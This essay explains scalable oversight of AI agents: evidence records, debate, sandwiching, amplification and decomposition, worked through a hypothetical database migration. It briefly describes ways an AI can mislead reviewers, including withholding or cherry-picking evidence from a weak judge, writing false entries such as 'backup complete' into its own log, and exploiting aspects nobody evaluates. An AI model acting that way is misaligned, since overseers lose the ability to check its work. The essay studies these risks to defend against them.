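# Dividing AI oversight between a model that organises evidence and a human or stronger model that interprets it

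## The reviewer's problem and the division of work

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI work that is too long, too numerous or too difficult for people to judge unaided. Researchers mostly use the term for work that is too difficult. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that keeps working after they reach broadly human-level performance. But length and number become a problem sooner. A person may be able to understand any single step taken by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line) but not have time to look at all of them.

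The shortage of reviewers' hours causes problems at the gate, where a person accepts, rejects or escalates an AI system's output or action. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work, most of them daily. The developers were experienced and worked in well-resourced firms, and they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Requiring a human at the gate doesn't change this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists ways human review can fail, which include the reviewer seeing too little, arriving too late, having no practical way to check the work, or lacking the authority to stop it. Mandatory review can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking, according to *READY or Not* (2026). *Risks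 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's workload and inserting known errors into the approval queue to test whether anybody catches them.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent has finished moving a company's customer database to a new system. Its log has 4,000 entries: commands, their output, error messages, and the agent's own notes. In its closing message, the agent lists all ten written requirements for the migration as met, including that no customer record goes missing. A reviewer must decide whether they were. Reading the log at ten seconds an entry would take her about eleven hours, and ten seconds is too little for any entry that matters.

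### Four operations

The reviewer's job contains four operations, and she need not perform all of them herself.

- **Selecting** means picking out, from the 4,000 entries, those that bear on a given requirement. For the missing-records requirement, suppose these are entry 2,317, a count of 1,204,816 customers before the transfer, and entry 3,940, the same count afterwards.
- **Structuring** means setting the two entries side by side under the requirement, with their numbers attached so that she can find them again.
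- **Interpreting** means working out what they show. Matching counts show that nothing went missing only if both counts cover the same customers.
- **Deciding** means accepting, rejecting or escalating. This depends on things outside the log, such as how long the company keeps its backup and what a lost customer costs.

A structuring model selects and organises evidence for an interpreter. The interpreter, a human or a stronger model, decides what that evidence shows. The structuring model gives the interpreter an evidence record, a structured list of claims, each linked to the exact source material said to support or oppose it. The entry numbers are the record's provenance, the information that lets a reader trace each item to its place in the original.

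The second and third operations overlap more than the list suggests, because selecting evidence always involves some interpretation. Filing two row counts under "no record goes missing" assumes that row counts help show whether records were lost, and choosing which entries to pull requires some understanding of how a migration loses data. Dividing the work can at best limit this interpretation and let the reviewer inspect it.

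### Weak structurers and weak judges

AI-assisted review can mean two different arrangements. In one, a weaker model organises the evidence and a stronger model or a competent human interprets it, as when a cheap model sorts the migration log for a senior database engineer. In the other, a stronger model supplies the evidence and a less capable human judges it, as when the agent that ran the migration presents the case for its own work to a manager who has never administered a database.

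In debate, two models argue opposing answers before a weaker judge, and most experiments test how well such a judge decides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about science-fiction stories that the judge was not allowed to read. In some runs the same model served as debater and judge, so the debaters' only advantage was having the text. By contrast, the engineer with the migration log can open any entry she likes but lacks time.

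A weak structurer mostly fails by missing or misfiling evidence, and a competent interpreter who becomes suspicious can go back to the log. A strong advocate, however, can choose evidence to mislead a weak judge, who cannot redo the work. Because the risks differ, success in one arrangement is poor evidence about the other.

Pure cases of the weak structurer are hard to find. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes close, but its structurer is fixed code rather than a model. The code extracts pieces of evidence from a code repository or an agent's run, keeps each one's source location, and groups them by activity. A monitor model then reads the grouped evidence and judges which of the agent's choices a user ought to verify. Across eight monitor models, this improved both the identification of those choices and the location of the evidence in most settings,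 compared with giving the monitor the original material. This is decent evidence that organising helps the interpreter, but the study didn't test whether an unreliable model can do the organising.

### Why an unreliable interpreter can still structure evidence

Suppose the structuring model reports that the migration lost no records. The log doesn't contain that verdict, so the reviewer can't simply look it up and must either trust the model or repeat its work. If the model instead reports that entry 2,317 contains the figure 1,204,816, a few lines of code can compare that with the log, and the result doesn't depend on how carefully the model chose the entry.

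Khan and colleagues built such a check into their experiment. When a debater quoted the story, a program looked for a direct match and marked the quotation as verified or unverified, and the judges had instructions to trust only the verified ones. They also tried taking parts of the transcript away. Model judges did worst when they saw arguments without quotations, since an advocate of the wrong answer could then lie more easily. They did best with quotations alone, better than with quotations and arguments together. So the experts' selection of evidence was worth having, and on balance their commentary on it made the judges worse. (The comparison used model judges only. For the human trials Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in, as the more natural thing to read.)

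Computer science has an older version of the idea in proof-carrying code, where an untrusted program supplies a proof along with its output and a small trusted checker verifies the proof. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this split to agents that answer questions about software. The model proposes records, and fixed code admits or refuses them and assigns each a grade. A record with only the model's prose is "filled". It becomes "cited" if its reference to a file and line points to a real location, and "witnessed" if the fixed code has itself run the program and observed the result. He and colleagues note that a valid citation does not establish that the model has read the cited code correctly. A quotation check therefore rules out only invented evidence, and the interpreter still has to catch evidence the model has misread.

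The arrangement depends on two conditions. The first is that somebody can verify the record without relying on the model that made it. A log the agent wrote about itself only partly meets this condition. If the agent typed "backup complete" in the log, the organising model can quote the entry accurately even if no backup exists. Output from the database server is better evidence, provided the agent could not alter it.

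The other condition is coverage, which means that the record must include whatever would change the verdict. In the invented migration, suppose the transfer job dropped 212 customers at entry 1,088 because it could not convert their names, and the count at entry 2,317 came after this. Both counts in the record would be accurate and both quotations would match the log, but a reviewer who checked only the record would not discover the loss, because the record omits entry 1,088.

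Khan and colleagues tested human judges in consultancy, the comparison condition for debate, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Poor coverage contributed to 74% of the judges' wrong verdicts, because they could not draw out key evidence that the consultant had avoided quoting. They could not tell an honest consultant with nothing more to show from a dishonest one withholding evidence. The 74% figure comes from weak judges facing an advocate, so it should not carry over to a structuring model with no side to defend. But a reviewer relying on such a model still cannot tell whether it has left evidence out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of people reviewing finished agent runs, one participant said they could check particular facts but could only trust that the agent's search had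 been complete.

### Sandwiching

To test whether this kind of assistance works, experimenters need a way to know the right answer when the assisted person doesn't. Ajeya Cotra proposed one in 2021, called sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues carried out an early test of it. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model's help but without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result. In the migration example, a database engineer would read the entire log over a couple of days, and the experimenters would compare her findings with what the reviewer concluded in half an hour with an evidence record.

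Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by using the answer keys of existing datasets in place of live experts and by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it. One task, MMLU, consists largely of practice exam questions, many of them specialised. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story.

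| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone. The two columns resemble the two arrangements, although the experiment didn't set out to compare them. On QuALITY the participants could read well but were short of time, and they used the model to find passages. One described asking for a quotation containing the answer, to check the model's claim against the story. They found it more helpful on factual questions than on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things. On MMLU the model supplied knowledge the participants lacked, and they had no source to check it against.

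There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Each task had only five participants, and the analysis left out the best one in each group, who had outscored the model without its help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which no real reviewer does. When their pooled answer reached 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

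Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raised a more damaging objection in *Confirmation bias*. They reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. That pattern suggests a simple strategy of answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest, which beats either party alone but involves no skill at catching the model's mistakes. In their own experiment, they gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, because few would have their own knowledge of these subjects. Participants scored 71% with the model's help, while the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Any claim that a division of work helps should have to show that it beats the model alone as well as the unaided human.

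*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a setting closer to ordinary work, in which non-experts direct a coding model in plain language. It measures how far their supervision falls short of an expert's.

### The case for the division and the case against it

Dividing the work can help because finding evidence is often the bottleneck, and evidence is easy to check once found. In an experiment in *StructAgent* (2026), a model judge picked the most credible of five attempts at a computer task. Its picks were harmful or close to random until it received structured evidence, such as the final contents of a spreadsheet, which made them useful. The paper describes the judge's quality as "bounded by evidence, not reasoning". Human interpretation can also help, since raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) were more accurate than the model on the cases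 where the model was unsure.

The case against dividing the work this way is that selecting evidence is already a large part of interpreting it, that the record doesn't show what was left out, and that a tidy record may make the reviewer more confident without making her more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people a checklist of requirements linked to the agent's log, which is almost the same as the record in the migration example. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand, so these results don't include the errors that an unreliable structuring model could add.

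## Dividing a hard question into parts

Decomposition means replacing one hard question with several easier ones and then combining their answers. The question of whether the migration met its ten requirements splits into ten questions, one for each requirement, and each of those splits further. To find out whether any customer record went missing, the reviewer could ask how many customers the old database held, how many the new one holds, and whether any step in between reported a failure. A structuring model of modest ability depends on decomposition because it may be able to find two row counts even if it cannot judge a migration.

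Researchers first developed this idea for training models rather than reviewing them. They wanted to train models on tasks that no person could demonstrate or grade, and hoped that a person could still handle the parts. In the main proposal, called amplification, a person or model answers a hard question with the help of many assistants, each of which handles one part.

### Iterated amplification

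Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned amplification into a training procedure. A human expert, H, works with a model, X, which at the start answers at random. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a sub-question whose answer would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds H writes an answer to the original question. The system records every step.
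2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers a large number of new questions. This spares the human from attending to each one.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, so that it learns to give in one go the answer that H′ and the copies of X reached together.

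Early in training, the model X is no help, so the human H correctly answers only the questions that H could answer alone. X learns to answer those. H can then leave the simple parts of slightly harder questions to X, and X learns to answer these harder questions next. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work that an enormous team of copies of H would do.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. In another, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. Shuffling 2k times can be split into shuffling k times and then shuffling the result k times more. A hand-written program did the splitting in place of a human. On all five problems, the model trained this way learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. The procedure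 called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the problem, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

So a model can learn a task when its only guidance is a way of splitting questions and combining answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not show that people can split real questions. To argue that people can, they rely on the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. They break the comparison into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into smaller questions such as how often each system would be out of service. They add that the split need not be efficient, as long as it makes the team a little better than a single copy of X.

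With this method, H can split a question about a hundred-page document without reading all of it, by looking at small parts as needed. That is useful to the reviewer with her 4,000 log entries, who is in roughly the same position. But the splitting happens only during training. The finished model answers in one step, possibly by a completely different route, and leaves none of the sub-answers that a reviewer needs to inspect before approving a migration.

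### Recursive reward modelling

In ordinary reward modelling, a person rates an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent learns to score well with the reward model. The person doesn't have to do the task but has to recognise when the agent has done it well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to extend this to work that a person can't evaluate unaided. The person trains a first agent on something simple enough to rate directly. That agent then helps the person evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

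Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a novel to rate it is slow, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each assistant's job is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train each assistant by rating its work. Leike and colleagues treat the method as a variant of iterated amplification in which the model learns from a reward rather than by imitating answers. The person splits the evaluation of a piece of work instead of the work itself, so the method is closer to what happens at a gate.

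The parts must cover every aspect of the work. If nobody evaluates some aspect, the agent can do anything with it without penalty. In the migration, a list of ten requirements that omitted access permissions would let an agent pass with every customer record open to the public. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the split and another look for omissions. They left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

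### Testing the factored cognition hypothesis

Both methods require that hard thinking can be divided into small, mostly independent tasks, an idea known as factored cognition. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 AI safety course in Paris, illustrates it with a question in theoretical physics. Someone who knows no physics can't answer it in 15 minutes. Could they do it with a hundred assistants who each have 15 minutes, or if each assistant had a hundred assistants of their own? The hypothesis is that people who work briefly on small pieces, without knowing the big picture, can together solve hard problems. This is an empirical claim and could be false, since some questions may not divide into pieces that make sense on their own, and for others the combined answer may be wrong even if each piece is sound.

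The non-profit Ought ran one of the most direct tests, using people instead of models. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. By design, no judge saw the review or the whole argument. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was. Another would see the main claim and estimate how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. A claim passed only if every step passed.

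The analysis covers 2,722 judgements of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With the full two-layer arguments, the most favourable settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. That would be a useful filter, though it rejects most true claims. But Ought picked those settings after seeing the data, and the judges disagreed so much that the choice of settings greatly affected the results. Under a more ordinary choice, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Two-layer arguments also did not clearly beat one-layer ones, so the experiment gives little support to the hope that more splitting improves accuracy.

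Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which was consistent with the claim. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but only through scattered remarks, and the opposing expert could not find a single short quotation to prove it.

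*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to a task of realistic size. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. A simple program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised every chunk, then summarised the joined summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing or comparing summaries for single steps of this process, without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

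Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a six, as human summaries sometimes did, but on average the model did much worse than people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because errors carried over from each stage to the next. The tree does help with review, because someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it back to the original passage.

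In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied a different benefit, faithfulness. A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. They compared chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning in one go, with factored decomposition, where the model writes sub-questions, answers each in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question, and then answers the original from the collected results. They tested one model, from the Claude 1.3 generation, on 1,200 questions.

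| | Direct answer, after worked examples | Chain of thought | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 79.7 | 86.0 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after an error was planted in the reasoning, % | – | 9.6 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, percentage points | 16.6 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by about four points, but it made the final answer depend much more on the written steps. A user's wrong suggestion also had less than half the effect, probably because the model doesn't see the suggestion while it answers the sub-questions. The methods hardly differed against another source of bias, worked examples whose correct answer was always "A". The same approach should help a model that organises evidence. If it has to report which row counts appear in the log, and isn't told which verdict would suit the agent or the reviewer,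 it should be less likely to slant its report towards that verdict. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't test the review of agent logs.

All three tests are old. Current models can read a whole novel in one pass, so a text rarely has to be split up to fit. But each judgement still needs to be small enough for a person to make or check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the 2026 sandwiching study of non-experts directing a coding model, split up the user's side of the work. Its system leads the user through a tree of small choices instead of asking for a full specification of a website. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't know" or "don't care", and the answers reshape the remaining branches.

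Across 37 test cases, mostly with another model playing the user, the resulting requirements documents matched the intended website better. The headline gain of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the share of satisfied requirements rose from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554. Google's coding tool reached 0.464 with no conversation, so the gain over the better alternative was about 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding rise was from 0.597 to 0.618. This is some evidence that small questions help people say what they want. A reviewer also needs people to state their requirements, because a structuring model can't file evidence under a requirement that nobody has written down.

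### How errors compound

Suppose the ten requirements split into forty sub-questions, and the structuring model answers each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all forty answers are right is 0.98^40, or about 0.45, so the model is more likely than not to make at least one mistake. To have a 95% chance of getting all forty right, it would need to be right 99.87% of the time on each.

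A mistake in one part doesn't always change the verdict. In the transit example, the better design may still rank first despite a wrong estimate of maintenance costs. A single mistake matters more in the migration example because every requirement must hold, so a false alarm on any of the forty is enough to block a sound migration until somebody looks into it.

The obvious fix is to have three copies of the model answer each sub-question and take the majority answer. The result can then be wrong only if at least two copies fail. If errors are independent, that happens about 0.12% of the time, and the chance that all forty answers are right rises from 45% to 95%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, with 20 disks and more than a million moves. The system chose every move by a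 vote among repeated samples from the model and finished without an error.

That success depended on the errors differing enough from one sample to the next, and a few moves still needed far more rounds of voting than the rest. The puzzle also suits this method because each move has a definite right answer and a short description of the disks' positions gives a voter the full context.

Voting can't correct errors that all the copies share. Suppose each copy is still 98% accurate, but half of the errors are shared, so that on 1% of sub-questions every copy gives the same wrong answer. Three-way voting then raises the chance of forty right answers to only 66%, and no number of extra copies can raise it above 67%. Copies of one model share their training, and they also lack the same information if the question leaves it out. Three copies that see only entries 2,317 and 3,940 of the migration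 log will all agree that no customers disappeared. Redundancy can correct slips, but not the effects of a misleading excerpt or a badly worded question. Correlated evidence causes similar trouble when someone combines the answers.

Another repair is a coordinator that checks all the answers for inconsistencies. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this by assuming that errors are independent, that one surviving error ruins the result, and that the coordinator catches a fixed share of errors. If it caught and fixed three quarters of them, the 45% in the example would become 82%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* reports that, in this comparison, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently and 4.4 when they had a central coordinator. These figures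 suggest that a coordinator prevents much of the growth in errors but still leaves a good deal of it, though they come from agents carrying out tasks and may not apply to agents sorting evidence.

This arithmetic assumes that correct parts combine into a correct whole. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case where they don't. An agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It has three sound routines, which work if it first asks each person for their preferences, then finds a restaurant everybody likes, and then books a table. If it instead books a table at every restaurant each person mentions and only afterwards looks for the overlap, it uses the same routines but makes unnecessary bookings.

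The lost customers in the migration are an example of this kind of failure. Both row counts are accurate, and the mistake is assuming that the first was taken before the job dropped any customers. Making every sub-answer accurate would not prevent this mistake.

Mai and colleagues propose training a model to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can solve and judge, hoping that if the parts are acceptable, the whole will be too. They call this part-to-complete generalization and say that nobody yet knows how far it holds. They also suggest making the parts about as hard as a person can reliably judge, rather than as small as possible, because very simple parts leave the difficult reasoning to the step that combines them, which nobody has checked.

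### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are hard to split because they span several fields and no one knows all of them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) keep the question whole and have specialists judge it from their own fields. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem is not in the heart. Yin and colleagues examine how useful such negative answers are.

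The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Across many questions, the "no" answers are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy.

Let K be the number of options and A the system's unknown accuracy. When the system is right, it never picks an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and because the specialist was chosen at random, there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that the specialist ruled out that option. Specialists therefore rule out the system's answer on a share (1 − A)/(K − 1) of questions. If there are four options and specialists rule out the system's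 answer 5% of the time, the system is wrong about 15% of the time, so its accuracy is about 85%.

Negative answers carry less information than ordinary ones. Matching the precision of n ordinary answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) negative ones, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. With four options and a system that is 80% accurate, that is 3.5 times as many. With 16 options and a system that is 20% accurate, it is 71 times as many. In experiments on medical abstracts, negative answers alone gave an estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary ones. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, negative answers gave 10.8% and ordinary ones 19.4%, and the estimate from negative answers varied widely from run to run. Combining both kinds of answer gave steadier estimates than either alone.

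No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the negative answers from the answer keys, so their simulated specialists never made mistakes, felt unsure or disagreed about where one field stops and the next begins. A more important limit at a gate is that the method estimates how often a system is right over many questions, and a single "no" seldom settles whether a particular output is right. The method can help a manager decide whether to trust a system in general, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve one migration needs other evidence.

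She could still borrow the idea. Yin and colleagues mention software faults, where the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is theirs. If they rule out every component but one, the fault is in the remaining one. This again requires an exhaustive split, so the list of components must be complete and the fault must not lie in how two of them interact.

### Judgements that need the whole context

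The most serious objection to decomposition is that some judgements can't be made from pieces, even good ones. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only one passage and reported a proposal of marriage. They worry more about themes that build up slowly, such as a growing resentment between two characters. Each sign of it may be too slight to include in a chapter summary, in which case the final summary misses the most important thing in the book. Ought met the same difficulty in a film review that recounted a character's repeated humiliations. The reviewer liked the film, but this was clear only from the paragraph as a whole.

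The same can happen in a migration log. A few scattered retries and slow responses mean little, but 300 of them, getting worse through the night, could mean that a disk is failing.

Defenders of decomposition reply that each piece can be sent with more context. Wu and colleagues gave the model its earlier summaries when it summarised a later passage, which helped but did not prevent the problem with the marriage proposal. Defenders also reply that the split can adapt, so that a puzzling answer prompts a new question. Ought expected deeper arguments to handle indirect evidence better, but had not shown that they do.

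Nobody takes in the whole context at once. Even a person who reads all 4,000 entries reads them one at a time, asking small questions along the way. But she carries over from one entry to the next much that she would never write in a summary, including a vague unease about the retries. An assistant who starts afresh on entry 3,000 has only what somebody thought worth passing on.

*AGISF Week 4* objects that some tasks have steps that must happen in order, so extra assistants can't speed them up. Christiano and colleagues had already answered this objection, since their copies of X can work one after another. The notes also mention the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of internet players advised by strong players, which suggests that many moderate judgements don't add up to one excellent judgement. The analogy is loose because the crowd voted on whole moves and did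 not divide the problem into parts. In favour of dividing the work, the notes point out that humanity reached the moon, which no individual could have done. But the engineers had years of shared context rather than 15 minutes each.

Recent work has shifted from whether decomposition works to when it works. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM* (2025) identifies three sources of error in splitting a long text: dependence between chunks, model errors that increase with input length, and mistakes in combining the results. Splitting helps when the length-related errors grow faster than the input and the chunks depend little on each other. A weaker model working in chunks can then clearly outperform a stronger one that reads everything at once. This is encouraging for using cheap models to organise evidence, but splitting should be avoided when the evidence's meaning lies in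 connections between distant entries.

For problems made up of explicit constraints, such as a timetable, *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) measures how tightly the parts are connected. It draws each unknown as a point and joins two points if they share a constraint. It then sorts the unknowns into overlapping groups, arranged in a tree, so that each group can be solved separately as long as neighbouring groups agree on the unknowns they share. The treewidth measures how large the biggest group has to be in the best possible arrangement. If it is small, the problem splits into loosely connected parts, but if it is large, somebody has to consider most of the problem at once. A log in ordinary language has no such diagram, so a reviewer can use this method only as a way of thinking about her case.

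How finely to split a question is also a matter of judgement. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls the best size for a sub-task an open question and warns that splitting too finely wastes effort on restating the situation and may disrupt deeper reasoning. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field, also leaves open which tasks can be usefully split. It cites a result in which delegating sub-tasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at spotting deception.

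Dividing work between a structuring model and an interpreter doesn't require the full factored cognition hypothesis. Ought's judges each saw one step, and nobody saw the whole. The migration reviewer sees all the sub-answers together, knows what the question was for, and can open the log when something looks odd. She can delegate parts of the search and still judge the evidence as a whole. This answers the objection when the evidence that matters reaches her. It doesn't help if the model looked at the 300 retries one by one and found each too trivial to pass on.

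## The evidence record: what it contains, what can be verified and what it can leave out

The structuring model gives the reviewer its findings as an evidence record, and the record's format limits what she can notice. If the format has no place for things the model looked for and didn't find, she won't know about them. A useful format also separates the parts a program can check from the parts that need judgement.

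### The fields of a record

Here is one entry, filled in for the requirement that no customer record goes missing.

| Field | Entry for the migration |
|---|---|
| Claim | The old and new databases held the same number of customers |
| Quotations | "customers: 1,204,816" and "customers: 1,204,816" |
| Location | Log entry 2,317 (output of the old database server) and entry 3,940 (output of the new one) |
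| Relation to the claim | Supports |
| Assumption | No customer disappeared before the first count. Status: assumed, not tested |
| Counter-evidence | None found. Searched entries 2,317 to 3,940 for failed or skipped writes |
| Not found | A customer count from before the transfer job started |

The claim is kept small enough for quotations to settle it. For example, one quotation from each database can show whether two counts match, but "the migration lost nothing" is a judgement that goes beyond those counts. The quotations are exact so that a program can match them to the source text, which it can't do with a paraphrase. The location given for each quotation includes whether the database server or the agent wrote the entry.

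The assumption row comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who classified the parts of an argument by their role. He called the reason evidence bears on a claim a warrant, and people often leave it unstated. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on his scheme. A model sorts passages from a set of documents into claims, evidence, warrants, support for the warrants, limits on the claims, and rebuttals. The system records each item's source, whether it came from the documents or was added later, and a person's assessment of it, such as confirmed or questioned. The model can propose changes to the argument, but they take effect only when a person accepts them.

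In one worked example, a researcher asks whether adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing therapy helps patients. The system returns sixteen supporting items, twelve of them from animal studies, and four opposing ones. No paper states the warrant that results in mice carry over to patients, so the system marks it as inferred. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, against 36.0% on the existing therapy alone. Without a place for the warrant, the record would have shown a claim with plenty of support.

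The relation field can mislead, because evidence that supports a claim may fit the opposite claim equally well. In another of their examples, an analyst compares two forecasts about whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence describes conditions assumed in both forecasts, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The two row counts have the same weakness, since they would also match if customers disappeared before the first count. A careful record therefore also includes how each item bears on the opposite claim.

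"Not found" needs its own field because a missing fact is different from a failed requirement. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had models prepare records of the allegations in Polish public procurement appeals. They labelled an allegation "undecidable" if the case file did not contain enough facts to settle it. A tribunal dismisses an unfounded allegation, but it would normally ask for more information about an undecidable one. In the migration, a failed backup is grounds for rejection, but a log that never mentions a backup is a reason to ask the agent's operator about it.

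### Which links a program can check

Checking is worthwhile only if it takes much less effort than redoing the work, as *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for AI systems that do research. The effort that checking saves varies greatly between the links in a record.

A formal proof is the easiest evidence to trust. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Live Science reported in September 2026, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that OpenAI's agents had found a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof, also in checkable form, that this can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao described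 in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity". Both proofs are correct, but they prove different statements, and a proof checker doesn't determine which one a reader needs. People still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what they meant.

Far simpler statements have the same problem. Suppose an engineer turns "no customer record goes missing" into a query that compares row counts before and after a database migration. The query gives a definite answer, but the counts also match if the migration loses one customer and duplicates another. A better query would check whether every customer number in the old database appears in the new one.

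Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, built the confirmation step into a tool for exploring arguments, such as a court case between two men who both claimed the same baseball. A user describes a new rule in plain English and a model translates it into formal notation. Fixed code rejects malformed translations, and a second model call comments on possible mismatches with the request. The user then sees the formal rule next to an English rendering and decides whether to accept it. Fixed code works out which conclusions follow only after the user accepts the rule. The user's confirmation matters because two runs may translate the same request differently. Bowers and colleagues don't test how often users notice a bad translation.

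String matching is enough to check quotations. Bowers and colleagues' tool compares every quotation in a model's answer with the exact passages the model received. If one doesn't match, the model gets one more try, and after a second failure the user sees only a short notice. A match shows only that the words exist in the source, a limitation that matters especially for numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by nine AI research agents and finds numbers that are real but attached to the wrong result. These numbers exist in the agents' own files, so a check that the value appears somewhere accepts almost all of them.

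The paper's stricter checker traces each number to the result it is supposed to describe. It was nearly always right when it certified a claim, but most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable, so a failed check is not evidence that a claim is false. In the migration log, 1,204,816 could just as well be a count of invoices, and the reviewer needs the surrounding words to rule that out.

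A single quotation also cannot capture evidence that lies in a pattern, such as the 300 retries that became more frequent through the night. For this kind of evidence, the record should include a search that code can rerun, such as one that counts the retries in each hour.

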